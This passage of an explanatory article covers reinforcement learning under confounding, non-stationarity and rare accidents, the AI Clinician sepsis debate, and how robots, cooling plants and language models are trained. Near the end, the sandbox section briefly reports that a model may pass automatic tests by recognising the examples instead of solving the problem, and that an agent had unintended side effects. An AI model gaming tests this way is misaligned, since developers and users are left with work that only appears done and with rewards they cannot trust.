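$$0.784\,h_{\text{high}} + 0.216\,h_{\text{low}} = 0.512, \qquad 0.385\,h_{\text{high}} + 0.615\,h_{\text{low}} = 0.812$$

The solution is 0.35 and 1.10. These values average to the right survival rate at each level of severity, though they are not probabilities themselves. For severe patients, for example, $0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 1.10 = 0.50$. Half of all patients have a high second test, so if everyone got the drug, the survival rate would be the average of 0.35 and 1.10, or 72.5%. This is the true rate, even though the analyst never observed severity.

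The method needs tests that distinguish severe patients from mild ones. If the second test were high in 55% of severe patients and 45% of mild ones, the scores would be about −1.5 and 3.0, and small sampling errors would change them considerably. If it were high equally often in both groups, the equations would have no solution.

*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) extended this idea from single decisions to POMDPs. In a sequence of decisions, observations before and after a given moment can serve as the two clues to the hidden state at that moment. The method requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and each observation must contain enough information about the next one, whatever the action. It fails if the hidden state is redrawn at random at every step, because earlier observations then contain no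 information about it.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a version of the method on a simulated doctor whose mood and impression of the patient influenced both the treatment and the reward. In a typical environment, importance sampling rated a worse policy above the doctor's once confounding exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new estimate stayed accurate. This took ten million runs of only four steps each. In another environment, which they had deliberately searched for, the equations were almost unsolvable at high levels of confounding and the estimates became noisy.

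Shi and colleagues replaced the table of scores with *bridge functions*, which a neural network can learn from continuous readings. In a toy problem with a true value of 4.94, their estimate was 5.01, whereas treating the observation as the state gave 7.0. Their method assumes that suitable bridge functions exist, which depends on how the recorded variables relate to the hidden state. Analysts cannot observe that state, so they have to justify the assumption using medical or engineering knowledge.

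### How strong would the confounder have to be?

Without good proxies, an analyst can still ask how much confounding it would take to overturn a conclusion. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, limit the hidden factor's influence on each choice with a number $\Gamma$:

$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid h, u)\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h, u)}{\pi_b(a \mid h, u')\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h, u')} \le \Gamma$$

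Here $h$ is the recorded history, $a$ and $a'$ are two actions, and $u$ and $u'$ are two values of the hidden factor. When $\Gamma = 1$ there is no confounding. In the drug example, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so $\Gamma$ is 16.

The records show how treated patients fared with the drug, but not how untreated patients would have fared with it. The limit means that the odds of survival in the two groups can differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma$ is 2, between 42% and 74% of the untreated patients would have survived with the drug. Averaging this with the 59% for treated patients gives the range for treating everyone:

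| Assumed $\Gamma$ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 80% |
| 2 | 50–67% | 73–84% |
| 3 | 46–70% | 69–86% |
| 16 | 34–77% | 50–89% |

The ranges begin to overlap at a $\Gamma$ of about 2.8. An analyst who assumed a $\Gamma$ of 2 would confidently recommend the wrong policy, while one who assumed 3 would correctly conclude that the records aren't enough to tell which policy is better. Analysts can't determine the right value from the records either, so Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions.

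The problem gets much worse if the hidden factor influences every decision in a sequence. Suppose survival depends only on a hidden coin toss, so treatment has no effect. With $\Gamma = 2$, doctors choose treatment A about 59% of the time for patients who will survive and 41% of the time for those who will not. After ten decisions, patients who got A every time are 32 times as likely to be survivors as non-survivors. The estimated survival rate if doctors always chose A is therefore 97%, although the true rate is 50%.

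Namkoong and colleagues therefore focus on cases where confounding affects only one known decision. Their example is whether to give antibiotics to a patient arriving at the hospital with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors may rely on unrecorded conditions for this first decision and then follow standard protocols. To find a lower bound, the method fits a prediction of the return, counting outcomes below the prediction $\Gamma$ times as much as outcomes above it.

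They compared policies with and without initial antibiotics in a sepsis simulator with at most five steps. Their bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, a narrow margin over the true value of 5. A cruder bound, which scales each importance weight by the worst possible factor, stopped distinguishing the policies at 1.75. Beyond about ten steps, the recorded treatments overlapped too little with the new policy for reliable estimates.

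In *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, Bruns-Smith (2022) is more pessimistic about medicine. If hidden factors vary independently from step to step, as oil price shocks might, an analyst can get useful bounds even when those factors affect every decision. But a patient's chronic illness or social circumstances persist from one decision to the next. Bruns-Smith found existing bounds for that case too conservative for practical use, even with a single confounded decision.

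### Forecasting the next run

Even a log without confounding covers only the past, and a policy's return can change over time. Suppose the current policy always earns 10 per run. A candidate would have earned 15 at the start of the log, but its return would have fallen steadily to 9 by the end. Its average over the log is 12, so an ordinary test would accept it, although it is already worse than the current policy.

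Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, forecast both policies' returns instead of averaging them. Their method, SPIN, is a Seldonian algorithm with these steps:

1. For each past run, estimate by importance sampling what a policy would have earned.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates over time and extend it to a future run.
3. Flip the sign of each deviation from the curve at random, refit the curve, and repeat many times. The spread of the forecasts gives a margin of error.
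4. Adopt the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the current policy's forecast.

As in the previous section, the candidate is chosen with one set of data and tested with another. In the example, its forecast would be slightly below 9, so the candidate would fail the test.

Forecasting works only if returns change smoothly. If they can jump, we can't bound the next return even with a long log. For example, a curve fitted to returns while a chiller was getting dirty would keep falling after the chiller was cleaned. Returns can also change a lot when the dynamics change only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, changing the transition probabilities by a total of 0.001 can change the expected return by almost 10. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume directly that each policy's return follows a smooth curve.

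They also assume that the policy does not cause the change. A new controller could slowly wear out a compressor by running it in a way the old one never did, and the log would contain no evidence of this effect.

In a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed over time, they counted how often each method adopted a worse policy. The target was at most 5%:

| Speed of change | SPIN | Test that assumes no change |
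|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% |

The ordinary test did worst when change was slow. Faster change made its estimates noisier, so it kept the old policy more often. SPIN slightly exceeded the target in two cases, which its theory allows because the guarantee is exact only in the limit of infinitely many runs. SPIN also gave up some improvement when nothing was changing.

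When operators know about an abrupt change, such as a software update, they can discard the old data and run the previous policy until they have collected a new log. But they have no guarantee that this policy is still safe in the meantime.

### Disasters too rare to appear in the log

A policy can improve average return and still be unacceptable. Suppose a new controller earns 1 more than the old one in every run, but in one run out of 10,000 it destroys a compressor at a cost of 1,000. It is better by 0.9 on average, so a correct test of average return should accept it. A trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of missing the accident entirely.

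An operator could test the accident rate separately. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without an accident is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that an accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 runs requires about 30,000 runs without an accident. At one run a day, that would take 82 years. If one accident occurs, the total rises to about 47,000 runs.

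These must be runs of the new policy, because runs of the old one need reweighting and provide less information. By the previous section's rule of thumb, the modest change of policy in its 20-step example would raise the requirement to about 66,000 recorded runs, and the larger change to about 590 million. A Seldonian algorithm can limit the probability of harm directly, but it still needs this much evidence. The runs must also be independent, and thousands of runs from one mild summer provide little evidence about a heatwave.

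Engineers can reduce the number of tests if they know how an accident would happen. Suppose the compressor breaks only when the controller gives a bad command and a separate safety switch also fails. If the controller and the switch each pass about 370 tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that both failure rates are below 1 in 100. The accident rate is then below 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but so few tests cannot establish independence. If the same power cut causes both failures, the accident rate could be close to 1 in 100.

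### What nobody has tried

No analysis of the records alone can reveal the effect of an action that nobody took. An assumption about how similar actions compare can sometimes put bounds on that effect. Suppose survival was 70% at a dose of 10 units and 74% at 20, and each extra unit changes survival by at most one percentage point. Survival at 15 units must then be between 69% and 75%. At 40 units it could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The one-point limit has to come from pharmacology, because the drug might become toxic at 30 units without any sign of it in the records.

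Steier recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy and, where coverage is poor, waiting for more data before deploying a new one. Collecting those data means trying actions missing from the existing data, which brings back the problem of safe exploration.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied offline reinforcement learning to sepsis, one of the most common causes of death in hospitals, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their system, the AI Clinician, learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, with one decision every four hours. The reward was positive if the patient survived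 and negative if not.

The AI Clinician is the policy that had the highest lower bound on its value among those from 500 models. On 79,073 admissions from other hospitals, its estimated value was 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Testing on separate data protects against choosing a model that only did well by luck, but confounding can still bias the estimate because doctors in the other hospitals also treat sicker patients differently.

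Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the evaluation gave almost no weight to patients whom the AI Clinician would have treated differently. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death lowered the doctors' score but hardly affected the AI Clinician's.

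Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreeing that the score for giving no drugs was misleading because it came only from the healthiest patients. They denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's score, since their system recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This is a good argument against that bias, but it does not rule out others. The exchange also confirmed that the evaluation method could seriously overrate a policy on these records.

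Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version, which recommended no treatment for hours while a patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. This is weaker evidence because they used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and showed a single patient's case. Their objection to the four-hour steps is stronger. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within four hours, the summary of that period may show normal pressure and a drug, but not the reason for giving it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse.

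The data also lacked enough examples of some recommended treatments, even though the AI Clinician could choose only from treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Doctors gave the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and at most 5% of the time in the other 237. Patients' records averaged about 14 steps, so even if doctors had given the recommended treatment half the time at every step, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received it throughout.

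Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for tests on current patients.

### Sepsis treatment in 2025 and 2026

The follow-up studies have moved slowly. According to a trial description on Syfrah, researchers first showed the AI Clinician's recommendations to off-duty doctors, using batches of patient data. The next study, XP2, was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. The registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists 64 planned participants and a planned completion date of June 2023. In June 2026 the study's status was still "unknown", and nobody had updated the entry since February 2023.

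Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for checking that the software works reliably in real time. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the study as enrolling. The study is observational, so it does not randomly assign patients to the system's recommendations.

The wider field of decision support in intensive care has a similar gap. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, reviewed randomised trials and called the clinical impact of these systems uncertain, because most studies develop models without testing them on new patients. Sepsis alerts, which warn doctors but do not choose treatments, have been tested further. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of one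 alert system covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But the doctors decided which alerts to act on, so confounding could also explain part of this difference.

New offline methods for sepsis still depend on old records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports, among other measures, how often its policy agrees with doctors, because the policy could not be tested on live patients. Agreement cannot show that a policy is better than the doctors, since a perfect copy of them would score highest. *EHR-MPC* (2026) evaluates its policy by importance sampling and on simulated patients, and concludes that neither check is sufficient alone.

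Conclusions from the same records can also change with the assumptions. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) estimated the effect of intravenous fluids from 500 intensive-care stays, using a total organ-failure score in which lower is better. A standard method estimated a score of 66.3 if fluids were always given and 67.2 if they never were, with widely overlapping margins of error. When the analysis allowed for treatments missing from the records, the estimates were 62.1 and 68.6, and the margins no longer overlapped.

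Testing policies on newer records can expose further weaknesses. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) audited two policies on a later hospital data set without retraining them. One relied on correlations with past treatments. According to the paper, this reliance becomes more hazardous as patients differ more from those in the training data.

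A randomised trial would remove the confounding, because chance would decide which patients' doctors received the recommendations. But it would need about 12,000 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%.

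## How do deployed systems get round these obstacles?

Since 2018, no trial has shown whether the AI Clinician helps patients. But policies trained by reinforcement learning already control walking humanoid robots, have run the cooling of real buildings and assemble boxes for a factory. Their developers made the four problems come up less often, without first solving them, in one of four ways: training in a simulator, learning on the real system within narrow limits, starting from human demonstrations, or training language models in sandboxes.

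### Train in simulation, then freeze the policy

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained its Figure 02 humanoid robot to walk. Thousands of simulated robots practised in parallel and gathered years of experience in a few hours. They earned reward for walking like a recorded human, keeping to the commanded speed, using little power and staying upright when pushed. Figure then copied the trained neural network onto physical robots without further tuning.

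A policy that has learned to exploit the details of one simulator may fall over on a real floor. *Domain randomisation* reduces this risk by varying the simulator's physics during training. Each of Figure's virtual robots had its own physical properties, and they met different terrains, motor behaviour, trips, slips and shoves. A single network had to control them all. If $\xi$ stands for one set of physical properties, training looks for the policy with the best average return:

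$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[ J(\pi, \xi) \right]$$

The designer chooses the distribution $p(\xi)$ and hopes that the real robot will behave like one more draw from it.

This choice can change which policy training selects. Suppose a brisk gait gets a reward of 10 on floors with good grip but falls and gets 0 on slippery ones, while a careful gait gets 8 on both. If 10% of the simulated floors are slippery, the brisk gait averages 9, so training selects it and the real robot falls on every slippery floor. If 30% are slippery, the brisk gait averages 7, so training selects the careful one. A robust MDP would yield the careful gait in both cases. A policy that could detect slipping and change gait in time would do better than either gait alone.

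The robotics company Figure shows ten robots walking with the same neural network. It reports that the network works despite differences between robots, changes in friction and external pushes, but gives no failure rates. The company acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots. A separate control loop on the robot closes part of the remaining gap between simulation and reality by correcting the motors' torque about a thousand times a second.

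According to the newsletter Understanding AI, practically every company that makes humanoids now uses simulation to teach them to walk. The start-up Skild gave its model the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated practice. The model could then control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn its legs in half.

The racing agent that beat champion players of the video game Gran Turismo also learned in simulation and then raced with a fixed policy. Gazi and colleagues point out that its developers trained it against varied opponents so that it would cope with different driving styles. But the races took place in the same simulator as the training, which makes the agent a much weaker test of transfer to the real world than a walking robot.

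Training in simulation removes the danger of exploration and most of the shortage of data. It also lets engineers give the learner privileged information about the hidden state. It helps least with changing conditions, because a frozen policy can handle only the conditions that its designers thought to simulate, or ones close to them. The main cost is the simulator. A company with a fleet of identical robots can spread that cost over all of them, but the Darmstadt engineers built a model for a single heating network, and their policy still did worse than the old rules.

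Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI recounts, a simulated robot hand could not learn to hammer a nail when rewarded only for success. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours, but its awkward grip would probably not work in reality, partly because the simulator modelled friction imperfectly.

More varied simulations may help. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation across 94,200 environments, and the resulting model could put an apple on a plate with a real robot. They did not attempt tasks such as inserting a peg or folding cloth, for which simulators are less accurate. Skild's chief executive expects that enough variety will eventually close the gap between simulation and reality, but most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic.

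### Learn on the real system within narrow limits

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the two buildings they cooled. Making one takes substantial work, which is hard to justify for an older building. Their agent therefore learned from the real cooling plants, and they retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far.

Every five minutes, the program generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings within the fixed limits. An ensemble of networks predicts each combination's energy use and its effect on the constrained sensor readings. The program then adds a margin based on how much the networks disagree, and discards any combination that might break a limit. For example, if the water must stay below 8°C, a combination with a predicted temperature of 7.5°C and a margin of 0.3°C passes, but one with a prediction of 7.3°C and a margin of 0.9°C fails because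 the water could reach 8.2°C.

Among the settings that pass, the agent normally adds the uncertainty to each energy estimate and picks the lowest total. Say one setting should use 500 kilowatts, give or take 10, and another 505, give or take 30. The agent picks the first, since 510 is less than 535. On the occasional exploratory step, it subtracts the uncertainty instead and leans towards the second, which might use as little as 475 kilowatts, compared with 490 for the first. If no setting passes, the old rule-based controller takes over again, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes. The building's own software also checks each command and can alter it.

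Each live test lasted three months. The agent and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and left out the first two hours after each handover. Compared with the old controller, the agent cut energy use by about 9% on a university campus and 13% in a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It kept the sensor readings within their limits about as often as the old controller did.

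The true benefit could be larger or smaller. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the tests, so an average plant might gain more. But most of the testing took place outside the hottest weather, and savings were smaller at high temperatures and loads, when the machines run close to capacity and the agent has less to decide.

The limits on this agent went beyond safety. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so deciding how many to run meant looking at least that far ahead. The engineers used hand-written rules for this decision, so the network had to predict only 15 minutes, or three steps, ahead. They also left out the order in which the chillers take turns, because its effects last for weeks. The agent therefore learned hardly anything about long-delayed consequences, which are a major reason reinforcement learning is difficult.

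The old controller's records were also poor training data. The controller always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so a network could predict energy use well while ignoring the settings. Ordinary measures of accuracy did not reveal this problem, which the engineers found by testing the network against a few dozen facts they already knew. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low and less when demand is high. To make the network use the settings, the engineers cut its inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50. They also trained it only on data collected while the agent was in control, although there were about ten times as many records from the old controller.

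All this took experts many hours, and Luo and colleagues concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked. They expect wide use to depend on reducing the engineering that each new building needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore counts their work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

Evidence from data centres is harder to judge. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre. It also cites Google's 2016 report that a neural network's recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40%. Critics faulted the report because others could not reproduce it and no independent experts had reviewed it.

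Some health apps send people suggestions, such as to take a walk, and learn when a suggestion is likely to help. Gazi and colleagues identify two challenges for these apps: the agent gets little interaction with each person, and conditions change so much between deployments that the designers have to revise the algorithm itself. The walking app HeartSteps, for instance, went first to inactive adults in the American Midwest, then twice to people with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and then to people with obesity in the Southwest.

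The usual response to the first challenge is to pool data from many users, which biases estimates somewhat towards the average person. Suppose the number of extra steps a user takes after a suggestion has a standard deviation of 1,000 from one occasion to the next, and users' true average responses have a standard deviation of 200. After ten suggestions, a user's own average is typically off by 316 steps, while the average for all users, if estimated accurately, is typically off by 200. Weighting the two by their reliability reduces the error to 169. After 100 suggestions, the user's own average is typically off by only 100, so the group average matters much less.

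Another way to learn from little data is to plan over a shorter period, which makes the estimates less noisy. But the agent may then overlook users' irritation, which builds up over weeks of notifications.

People largely handle the second challenge. In a clinical trial, the team must usually fix the learning algorithm in advance, because changing it midway could invalidate the results. The policy adapts to users during the trial, and the researchers redesign the algorithm before the next one. Gazi and colleagues see promise in several recent trials but say these challenges have held back wider use.

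### Start from demonstrations and improve in supervised rounds

A robot that already succeeds some of the time has successes to reinforce. In the hammering experiment, 25 human demonstrations cut the learning time from 50 hours to about six and led to a better grip. Robot developers now often start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network trained on many recorded demonstrations that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They then use reinforcement learning to improve a competent policy rather than to find one from scratch.

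In their report on the model $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), of the company Physical Intelligence, describe a method that works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. A program labels each recorded action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it brought success closer than the value network had predicted.
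4. The robot's network trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input. When it next runs, it always receives the label "positive".

If the value network predicts 100 more steps and then, ten steps later, predicts 80, the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the later prediction is 95, the robot is five steps behind. The program compares this gain or loss with a threshold chosen for the task to decide whether to mark the robot's action as positive. It always marks human corrections as positive.

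For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts on four robots with no corrections. The success rate passed 90% after one round, and after two rounds the robots folded 50% more items an hour. Assembling cardboard boxes took more data, with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 corrected ones in each of two rounds. If every attempt had used the full ten minutes allowed, the two rounds would have taken 320 hours of robot time. The final policy folded and labelled the box in about 90% of attempts.

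Success rates were above 90% on all the tasks except folding varied laundry, where the team measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. On that task and on making espresso, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

People still had to judge the outcomes, correct mistakes and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues also describe the robots' exploration as largely greedy. New solutions came from random variation in an already reasonable policy or from the human corrections. This makes practice safer, but a robot is unlikely to discover a technique very different from any it has seen.

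Two papers from September 2026 tried to reduce the human work. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li et al., 2026), each attempt begins with the objects where the previous one left them. The eight tabletop tasks come in four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene, and the program favours those that the robot has recently done badly. A task with a 50% success rate gets five times the weight of one with 90%. The same model judges whether each attempt succeeded by comparing images from before and after, and its verdicts matched human judgement on all 100 test pairs.

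The robot's main network stays frozen while a smaller one learns to correct its movements. A correction takes effect only if a value network predicts that it will help. Otherwise the robot makes the original movement. This resembles SOOPER's switching rule, but it guards against worse performance rather than harm.

In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 cases the robot had dropped something in an awkward position, in seven it had wedged objects together, and in two it had put an object out of reach. The longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes. Fang and colleagues say that most of these failures left objects in positions that the training data barely covered.

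Many tasks fail mainly at one delicate step. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of a screwdriver, which is easy to pick up but hard to line up with a tiny screw. If a task has three steps that each succeed 95% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds in 43% of attempts. Raising the weak step to 90% would increase this to 77%, while raising the other three to 99% would increase it only to 49%.

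In *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the robot practise only the steps it performs poorly. People identify these steps, specify which movements the learner may adjust and by how much, and define success. Coding agents write the programs that start and judge each attempt, and that reset the scene when the robot can do so itself.

| Study and task | Before | After | Human help during practice |
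|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues: eight tabletop tasks | 55% | 71.9% | 30 scene recoveries in one six-hour run |
| Su and colleagues: moving a cable between routers | 50% | 95% | Resets when the robot could not manage them |
| Su and colleagues: share of ten toy bricks sorted | 54% | 82% | Resets when the robot could not manage them |
| Su and colleagues: putting earbuds in their case | 10% | 40% | Resets and checks on the automatic labels |

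Practice took only 29 minutes for the cable and 17 for the bricks, excluding resets and pauses for computing. The brick result depended on a single flaw, a gripper that did not close far enough because the robot had learned from larger bricks. Su and colleagues combined the bricks and earbuds into one average improvement, from 32% to 61%, and the earbud figures above are calculated from that average. Each result comes from only 20 attempts, and a robot with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in at least 19 of 20 about 7% of the time.

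Other systems rely more heavily on human corrections. *BEE* (2026) assumes that free exploration is impractical on real robots. It finds that human corrections are consistent in some directions of movement and variable in others, so copying them exactly is a mistake. Its learner stays close to the corrections in the consistent directions and has more freedom in the others. It averaged a 91.2% success rate across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods with the same amount of online data.

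In theoretical work on asking for help, the agent decides when to consult its mentor. In deployed systems, a person usually watches and decides when to step in, so safety depends on that person's attention. This arrangement works because most mistakes unfold slowly and do little damage. If a robot drops a mug, for example, an operator can usually pick it up.

### Train language models in sandboxes

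Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks such as programming and mathematics. A model that writes software works in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment where it can edit files and run commands. When it finishes, automatic tests check the program and the model receives a reward of 1 or 0. The developers then delete the sandbox and start a fresh copy, so nothing of value is lost even if the model has wiped every file.

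A sandbox has two advantages over most robot simulators. It runs real software, so training differs little from deployment, much as with the Gran Turismo racer. Developers can also run thousands of copies at once, and can in principle copy a half-finished task and try several continuations. Several of the lower bounds on learning with function approximation no longer apply when the agent can restart from any state like this.

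The method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If the model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, a batch of 64 attempts will almost certainly contain a success to learn from. If it succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts, about 6% of batches will. Earlier training on human text provides this initial competence, as demonstrations do for a robot.

Automatic checking works only when a program can assess the result. Tests can confirm that code runs correctly on chosen examples, but a model may pass them by recognising the examples instead of solving the problem. No such test exists for advice to a patient or a manager, and the real outcome may take months to appear. Sandboxes also need careful construction, because they block only the actions their builders thought of. Alibaba has reported unintended side effects while training its ROME agent. Once a trained model works on somebody's actual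 files, its mistakes can damage them.

### Smaller obstacles, or well-chosen routes?

These successes may mean that the obstacles matter less than researchers thought. The discouraging theorems describe worst cases, and real tasks have helpful structure. A cooling agent saved energy with about 10,000 samples a month, although its plant has far too many states for it to visit them all. Amin and colleagues treat camera images as the full state and get success rates above 90%, although they acknowledge that this assumption is not true in general. Pretrained networks seem to supply much of the knowledge that the theorems assume an agent lacks.

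The other interpretation is that these systems succeed by avoiding the obstacles. None of the agents in this section explored freely where a mistake could not be undone. Figure's robots fell in simulation, the cooling agent chose among settings that had already passed a safety check, and the tabletop robot practised tasks that reverse one another. Even SOOPER's race car, which did learn in the real world, could touch the tyres without serious consequences. There is also a selection effect, because developers choose tasks that suit their methods and seldom publish their failures.

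The evidence on function approximation is mixed. The cooling agent and $\pi^*_{0.6}$ both learn values from observed rewards without bootstrapping, which removes one part of the deadly triad. The two September systems combine all three parts (bootstrapping, old data and neural networks) and still work. But in both, a frozen policy supplies most of the behaviour and the learner can make only small corrections, which limits the damage from a wrong value. The triad looks manageable under those conditions, but these results don't show that it has gone away. Partial observability has probably been less troublesome than the worst cases suggest, at least in tasks where a few camera views show nearly everything that matters.

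The second reading fits better for safe exploration and for change. When something unforeseen happens, people still do most of the adapting, by rearranging the objects, loosening a badly chosen limit or redesigning the app. The first reading would have stronger support if an agent practised on equipment it could ruin and learned something that was in neither its simulator nor its demonstrations.
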